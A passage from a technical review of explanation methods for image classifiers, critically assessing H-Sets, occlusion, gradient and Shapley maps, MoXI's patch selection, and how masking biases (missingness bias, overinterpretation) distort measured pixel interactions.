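| Gini index for five full sets | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Measured Gini index | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The sets therefore seem to fill up nearly every time. This would explain why changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference to sparsity or faithfulness, which the researchers took as a sign that the method is robust. If hundreds of extra pixels pass even the strictest threshold, the size of a set is weak evidence of the size of any unit the classifier uses.

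### Classifier or segmentation model?

The researchers use example pictures to argue that the sets correspond to distinctive parts of objects. SAM could explain some of this match, because it was built to find coherent regions. How much influence it has depends on which of two descriptions of the method is right. In the main text, SAM restricts merging so that it happens preferentially within one region, but in the published algorithm, SAM only helps choose the seeds, and the search then covers the whole picture.

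Even in the published algorithm, SAM can make the sets look more like object parts. After choosing a seed, the algorithm discards the regions that contain it, so the next seed must come from elsewhere. This could spread five sets over a beak, a wing and a tail even if the classifier relied almost entirely on the beak.

The researchers repeated their tests with Quickshift, an older segmentation method that groups pixels by colour and position, and without any segmentation. They also tried random seeds. Averaged over the four networks, the faithfulness scores were:

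| Seeds | Segmentation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | SAM | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | Quickshift | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | None | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Random | SAM | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.53 |

SAM segmentation improved faithfulness a little on average, mostly for ResNet-101 on ImageNet and for three of the four networks on CUB. Replacing the Integrated Gradients seeds with random ones reduced faithfulness more than removing the segmentation did. Much of the method's faithfulness therefore comes from an ordinary Integrated Gradients saliency map, which selects pixels that are important individually.

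These ablations don't show where the resemblance to parts comes from. They measure whether the marked pixels matter to the classifier, and a set could score well while covering half an eye and some of the cheek. The researchers didn't compare the sets' outlines with labelled parts, with or without SAM.

They also didn't test growing the sets from the same seeds by adding the nearest pixels, which could have shown whether the Hessian contributes anything beyond closeness. The results for small sets make this comparison more important. With at most 250 members per set, faithfulness for MobileNetV3 on ImageNet was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the standard 2,000, so most of the pixels in a full set may add little.

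A direct test would be to label the beak, eye and wing in some CUB photographs and run the method without segmentation. The results would support the part hypothesis if the pixel sets found from the Hessian stayed within the labelled parts more often than same-sized sets of nearest pixels. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the grouping comes from the network's design rather than from training.

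### A planted patch

The researchers also tested whether SAM might make the explanation mark the object even when the classifier relies on something meaningless. They used DecoyMNIST, in which each handwritten digit comes with a patch correlated with the correct answer. A classifier trained on these pictures can use the patch and ignore the digit. In their example, the method marks the patch instead of the digit.

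This is good evidence that SAM doesn't always direct the method to the object, although the researchers show only one figure and report no score for the test. But it doesn't show that the Hessian determined the shape of the set. The patch is a compact block, so nearest-pixel sets would probably have marked it too. Integrated Gradients may also have placed a seed on the patch from the start, since the classifier depends on it.

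The researchers attribute the success to scores derived "strictly from second-order derivatives", but their algorithm calculates the scores from gradients, so an ordinary saliency map might have found the patch just as well.

### Whether the sets can reach across an object

The researchers seem to use "local" to describe interactions near a particular input, rather than an average over many pictures. The pixels don't have to be close together. The Hessian row for a pixel on a beak also has entries for pixels on the tail, so the published algorithm could join the two directly.

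If SAM restricts merging, as the main text describes, a set can rarely include both a bird's head and its tail unless one region covers the whole bird. The limit on set size could have a similar effect. If nearby pixels interact most strongly, as Singhvi and colleagues found in small images, they could fill the set before any distant pixel is added.

Merging could still produce a set that stretches across the object. A pixel on the beak might interact with its neighbour, that neighbour with the next, and so on to the tail. Such a chain wouldn't show that its two ends interact, just as x₁ and x₃ don't interact in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. To find evidence of global structure, the researchers would have to check the Hessian entries that pair beak pixels with tail pixels. They don't report these entries, or how often merging adds pixels that don't interact directly with the seed.

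The researchers haven't yet adapted the method to vision transformers, which they say is difficult because transformers process images as tokens. Their results therefore don't cover SigLIP and DINOv2, which recognised far more visual anagrams than the convolutional ResNet-50 and may be more likely to have strong interactions between distant parts.

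## What interactions show that saliency and occlusion maps do not

A region's effect on a classifier's output often depends on what else is visible. Saliency and occlusion maps can't show this because they give each region a single score. They are still the usual starting point for finding which regions a classifier relies on, and they are much easier to read than a list of interacting pairs.

### How the maps work

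The simplest method is to cover part of the picture and see how the class score changes. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 by moving a small grey square across a picture and recording how far the score fell at each position, which produces an occlusion map. In one of their pictures, the "Pomeranian" score depended mostly on the dog's face. The method needs hundreds of runs of the network for each picture, and the shape and colour of the square are arbitrary.

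A gradient saliency map needs only one backward pass through the network, which gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. Integrated Gradients, which the H-Sets researchers used to choose their seeds, adds up these derivatives along a path from a blank picture x′ to the real picture x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

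The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two pictures.

Grad-CAM uses the features of a late convolutional layer instead of pixels. Each feature channel hᵏ is a coarse grid of responses. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight α_k for the channel, then calculates a weighted sum of the channels at each position:

$$\mathrm{map}_{ij}=\sum_k\alpha_k\,h^k_{ij}.$$

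The map is blurry because the grid is coarse.

A Shapley map gives each region its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of regions, so researchers usually average over a random sample of subsets.

### One score per region for the toy classifiers

The methods give the following scores for the left eye, right eye and mouth. The gradients come from the smooth versions of the toy classifiers.

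| Map | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient at the full picture | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 2, 2, 1 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 | 5/2, 5/2, 0 |

All the maps describe A correctly, because A only adds up its evidence. C depends entirely on the eyes, but its occlusion map is blank because masking one eye makes no difference while the other is visible.

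The Shapley map for C shows the eyes, but a classifier that added 2.5 for each eye would have the same map. The map for B is also identical to that of a classifier that adds 5/3 for each of the three regions. If we mask the mouth, the additive classifier still scores 3.3 and B scores 0. The map doesn't show this difference because it divides B's joint effect equally among the three regions. The interaction between the eyes does show it, because with the mouth visible it is 5 in B and 0 in the additive classifier.

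An occlusion map does contain a little information about interactions. Without interactions, the separate falls add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked picture. In general, the two sides differ by a weighted sum of the Harsanyi dividends:

$$\sum_i\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\big]-\big[v(N)-v(\varnothing)\big]=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}(|S|-1)\,D(S).$$

The result is 0 for A, 10 for B and −5 for C. Any value other than 0 proves that some regions interact, but not which ones. Regions may still interact when the result is 0, because synergy in one place can cancel redundancy in another.

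### Choosing patches one at a time

When someone uses a saliency or occlusion map to choose a small group of important patches, the highest-scoring patches may all provide the same evidence. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (CVPR 2024) addresses this redundancy with a method called MoXI.

MoXI's insertion procedure starts with a fully masked picture. It reveals each patch alone and keeps the one that gives the highest class score. It then tries each remaining patch together with the first, keeps the best, and continues until the network names the correct class. If S is the set of patches kept so far, the gain from adding patch b is

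$$v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)=\big[v(\{b\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\big[v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)\big].$$

The first bracket is the patch's effect when the rest of the picture is masked, and the second is its interaction with S, treated as a single region. A patch that repeats what S already provides has a negative interaction with S, so a patch with a smaller effect of its own can rank above it.

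The researchers illustrate this with pictures of four handwritten digits, where a network has to add up the digits but count repeated ones only once. Suppose the digits are 9, 9, 5 and 3, so the answer is 17. If we rank the digits by their separate effects, we reveal both nines first, for a total of only 9. MoXI reveals one nine, the five and the three, and reaches 17 with one digit still hidden. In their tests, MoXI was more accurate than rankings by separate effects or Shapley values when two or three digits were visible. However, every test picture included the largest digit twice, which is the case that suits MoXI best.

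The deletion procedure works in the opposite direction, starting with the complete picture and repeatedly masking whichever patch lowers the score most until the network makes a mistake. Redundancy now makes a patch more likely to be chosen, because masking two patches lowers the score by the sum of their separate effects minus their interaction. The conference paper's formula for this step doesn't follow from its definitions, and a revised version replaces it. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, because it compares the outputs directly.

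With 196 patches, MoXI needs at most 19,306 runs of the network, while an exact Shapley map needs the output for about 10⁵⁹ subsets. MoXI's maximum number of runs grows with the square of the number of patches, while the number of subsets grows exponentially. MoXI usually stops much earlier, after a median of 6 patches (1,161 runs) for insertion and 10 patches (1,915 runs) for deletion.

MoXI saves this time by using only one context at each step, either a nearly blank picture for insertion or a nearly complete one for deletion. It therefore measures something different from the Shapley value, which averages over every context.

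As a result, each procedure can miss regions that the other finds. Suppose we add background patches to toy classifier B. Revealing any single patch leaves the score at 0, so insertion can't distinguish an eye from a patch of wall at its first step. Deletion finds one of B's three regions immediately. For C, insertion finds an eye immediately, but deletion can't identify a useful first patch because removing any single patch leaves the score unchanged. Running both procedures is therefore more informative than running either alone, although both could fail on a classifier with a more complicated rule.

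### The duck and the sea

The main example in the MoXI paper is a photograph of a duck on the sea, classified by ViT-T, a small vision transformer. Grad-CAM, the Shapley map and attention rollout (which combines the attention weights from a transformer's layers) all highlighted the duck. MoXI's insertion procedure selected patches of both duck and sea, while its deletion procedure selected only duck patches.

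The researchers conclude that the duck and the sea act in synergy to affect the classifier's confidence. Insertion can't establish this, because MoXI can select the sea even when there is no synergy between them. Suppose one duck patch adds 3 to the logit. A second duck patch would add 3 alone but only 1 after the first, while a sea patch adds 2 in either case. MoXI then selects the sea patch because the duck patches are redundant with each other, although the interaction between duck and sea is 0.

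The output scale also makes it hard to infer synergy from the patches MoXI chooses. MoXI chooses the same patches whether the output is probability or log odds, because the two rise together. But the interaction between patches can be positive on one scale and zero or negative on the other, as in the earlier two-patch example. To establish synergy, the researchers would have to show that the sea raises the logit more when the duck is visible than when it isn't.

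The example shows that a little sea helps this network to recognise the duck when most of the picture is hidden. A map that highlights only the duck would not show this. The deletion result suggests that the sea matters less once the whole duck is visible. This differs from Cheng and colleagues' explanation of the merganser, but they used a different network and averaged over pairs of patches throughout the picture.

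As with the merganser, even real synergy with the sea would support neither the part hypothesis nor the global one.

### Testing for confidence after selecting for it

To test the method, the researchers used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the transformer classified correctly, one from each class. They revealed patches in the order each method recommended and recorded the accuracy. They then started with complete pictures and masked the most important patches first:

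| Method | Accuracy with 4% of the picture visible | Accuracy with 10% masked |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley values | 25% | – |
| Attention rollout | 4% | About 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | About 79% |

MoXI appears far better than the other methods on a test that strongly favours it. At each step of the insertion procedure, MoXI chooses the patch that most increases the network's confidence in the class. The test then checks whether the same network, with the same kind of masking, predicts that class. MoXI also uses a separate order of patches for each of the two tests, while the other methods have to use one order for both.

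The result shows that about eight of the 196 patches are enough for this network to classify most pictures, and that the other maps don't find them. But it doesn't show that MoXI better explains what the network uses when the whole picture is visible. The most useful comparison for judging interactions is with the researchers' simplified version of MoXI, which ranks patches by their separate effects on a masked picture. The full method did better, so avoiding redundancy between patches helps.

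The researchers also damaged the chosen patches with noise and fog instead of masking them. Accuracy still fell fastest when MoXI chose the patches, so its choices don't depend entirely on one kind of masking. Attention rollout did slightly better than MoXI with adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to cause mistakes). In the H-Sets comparison, which filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, MoXI beat Integrated Gradients in only four of eight cases.

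### When a masked picture looks like a crossword

Tests of this kind assume that masking a region makes the network behave as if the region were absent. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that the mask itself can change the prediction, which they call missingness bias. For a ResNet-50, they blacked out 16-by-16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For the transformer ViT-S, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so the network processed only the remaining patches.

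As more of each picture was blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its wrong predictions had little to do with its original predictions. Removing unimportant patches first also changed its predictions quickly. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. Black squares affected the transformer less than the ResNet, but dropping tokens worked better still.

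Missingness bias can make explanations useless. LIME, a common method, masks random combinations of an image's regions, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses each region's weight as its score. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight masking colours, usually masking about a thousand combinations per picture. For the ResNet, the top regions under different colours overlapped little more than random choices would. Masking the top regions also changed the ResNet's predictions no faster than masking random ones. For the transformer, LIME's choices were clearly better than random.

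Interactions are vulnerable to the same bias. Suppose a picture scores 5, and the content of two background patches has no effect on the score. Masking either patch alone leaves the score at 5, but masking both makes the picture look slightly like a crossword, which lowers the score to 3. The interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 + 3 = −2, which looks like redundancy between the two patches.

Not every bias has this effect. Suppose masking k patches shifts the score by h(k), whichever patches they are. For a pair measured with m other patches masked, the shift in the interaction is

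$$h(m)-2h(m+1)+h(m+2).$$

If the bias grows in proportion to the number of masked patches, it does not affect the interaction. If it grows faster or slower as more patches are masked, it shifts the interaction by the same amount for every pair measured in contexts of the same size, so we could still compare same-part pairs with cross-part pairs.

The positions of the masked patches also matter. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the most important patches first, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 34% across all the shares of the picture they masked. When they chose patches at random, the average was 18%, even though more of the important patches stayed visible. They attribute this to the scattered black squares, which look more like a maze than one large black area does. Masking two adjacent patches likewise creates one rectangle instead of two separate squares, so part of the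 difference between short-range and long-range interactions could come from the masks, especially when much of the rest of the picture is hidden.

### Attempts to remove the bias

One solution is to train the network on masked pictures. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, and its predictions became much more stable. LIME's choices also became better than random again. But retraining produces a different network, whose interactions may differ from those of the original.

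Layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, avoids retraining. With it, a ResNet-50 was still more than 70% accurate on ImageNet after they removed half the patches at random. Averaged over all the fractions of the image removed, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 24% when grey squares replaced the missing patches and 18% when black squares did.

They also found that the outline of a mask can reveal which object it covers. They covered objects with masks of exactly the same shape, then repeated the test after cutting each mask into four pieces and moving the pieces to opposite corners. For sunglasses, an exact black or grey mask still helped the ResNet name the object, presumably because the mask looked like sunglasses. Training with grey patches made the ResNet more tolerant of masking but didn't stop it from using the outline.

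In the experiments with hand-labelled face parts, a black mask in the shape of an eye may still look like an eye, so the measurement would underestimate the effect of losing the eye and any interactions that depend on it. Square patches reveal less about a part but follow its boundaries less closely.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes too far in saying that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias entirely in transformers. Its evidence is masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 doesn't, but a few scattered tokens are still unlike a complete training picture. Dropping tokens also changes how attention divides its weight among the remaining patches, which created an interaction of −2/3 in the earlier example.

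Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that black patches can also seriously bias transformers. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on brain scans. In one example, masking irrelevant areas changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

Their correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its logits z, using a matrix W and a list of constants b:

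$$z_{\text{corrected}}=Wz+b.$$

W and b are chosen so that predictions for masked pictures match the network's predictions for the complete ones. This made LIME and Shapley scores more accurate on brain scans. Across medical images, text and tables, it often reduced the bias more than retraining or attention masking, which blocks attention to the masked patches.

The constant part of the bias cancels in the second difference, as does the correction's constant b, so a single correction of this kind turns the interaction into WΔz. Sridhar and colleagues get better results with a separate correction for each fraction of the image masked. But the four outputs in an interaction don't all have the same number of masked patches, so they would use different corrections. Any curvature in how the corrections change with the number of masked patches would appear as an interaction.

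The measure of bias is also too coarse to validate interactions. It compares how often the network predicts each class before and after masking, so a network that predicted random classes in the right proportions would have no measured bias. The researchers also found that accuracy improved, but measuring an interaction requires reliable scores for four particular versions of one picture.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

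MoXI's patches are large enough to contain recognisable details. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched over individual pixels instead and found sets of pixels that were meaningless to people.

For CIFAR-10, their search repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% of each image was left, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. A ResNet-18 classified the images from these remaining pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on complete images. Four people who saw the remaining pixels of 100 images classified only 19.2% correctly. On pixels chosen at random, the network's accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing.

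The size of the search partly explains the result. There are around 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so the search had a good chance of finding some sets that happened to suit the network. When sets were chosen for one ResNet-18, a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

Carter and colleagues argue that the chosen pixels nevertheless contain real patterns in the data. When they trained new ResNet-18 networks on only these pixels, the networks reached 95.0% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. But the original network chose which pixels to keep, and its choices may have encoded its predictions. If it kept pixels in one arrangement for birds and another for trucks, a new network could learn the arrangements instead of anything about birds or trucks.

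On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels were near the image border. For a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and table, and for traffic lights, they mostly showed the sky.

These results make it harder to interpret interactions measured in nearly blank pictures. If a network can be confident about a few pixels that nobody can recognise, strong interactions in such contexts may reflect its response to speckled images more than the objects pictured. STII gives these contexts the most weight. Larger patches reduce the problem.

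The scattered pixels aren't evidence of interactions by themselves, because an additive network can also have small sets of pixels that are sufficient for its prediction. They also don't show that the network ignores parts or global structure in complete images, because a set that is sufficient alone may contribute little when the rest of the image is visible.

### Where a single score per region is better

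Single-region maps are much cheaper. With 196 patches, an occlusion map takes 197 runs of the network. Measuring every pair in the complete picture takes 19,307 runs, and that covers only one context. The revised version of *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* reports average times for 100 pictures with ViT-T:

| Method | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.02 |
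| Grad-CAM | 0.15 |
| MoXI, insertion | 0.60 |
| MoXI, deletion | 1.34 |
| Shapley values, with 200 samples | 17.9 |

MoXI is fast enough for most purposes, but it finds one group of patches without measuring how each pair interacts.

Maps are also easier to read than interactions. We can show 196 patch scores as colours on the original picture, but for 19,110 pairs we would need to draw a separate map for each patch or show only the strongest links.

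Single-region scores should also be less noisy than interactions. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, while an interaction combines four. If the outputs have equal and independent noise, the interaction has about 1.4 times as much. The effect it measures may also be smaller. Another problem is that MoXI's insertion procedure can stop while confidence in the correct class is still low, and adding more patches can then change the prediction. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum confidence before it stops.

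Stability isn't always a good sign, though. Bau describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which some gradient-based maps hardly changed after the researchers scrambled the network's top layer. The network could no longer classify pictures accurately, so those maps can't have depended much on what it had learned there. Grad-CAM maps deteriorated immediately, as they should.

Recent work continues to improve single-region maps. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) calculate Shapley scores on a hierarchy of regions that follows the structure of each picture. They report that their method takes less computation and matches visible structures better than existing methods, and the 20 people in their user study preferred its maps.

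This may be an improvement for someone who wants to see roughly where a classifier's evidence lies. But, as with SAM in H-Sets, part-like outlines in the maps aren't evidence that the classifier uses parts. People's preferences don't settle that question either, because, as Carter and colleagues point out, an accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on meaningless pixels should look meaningless.
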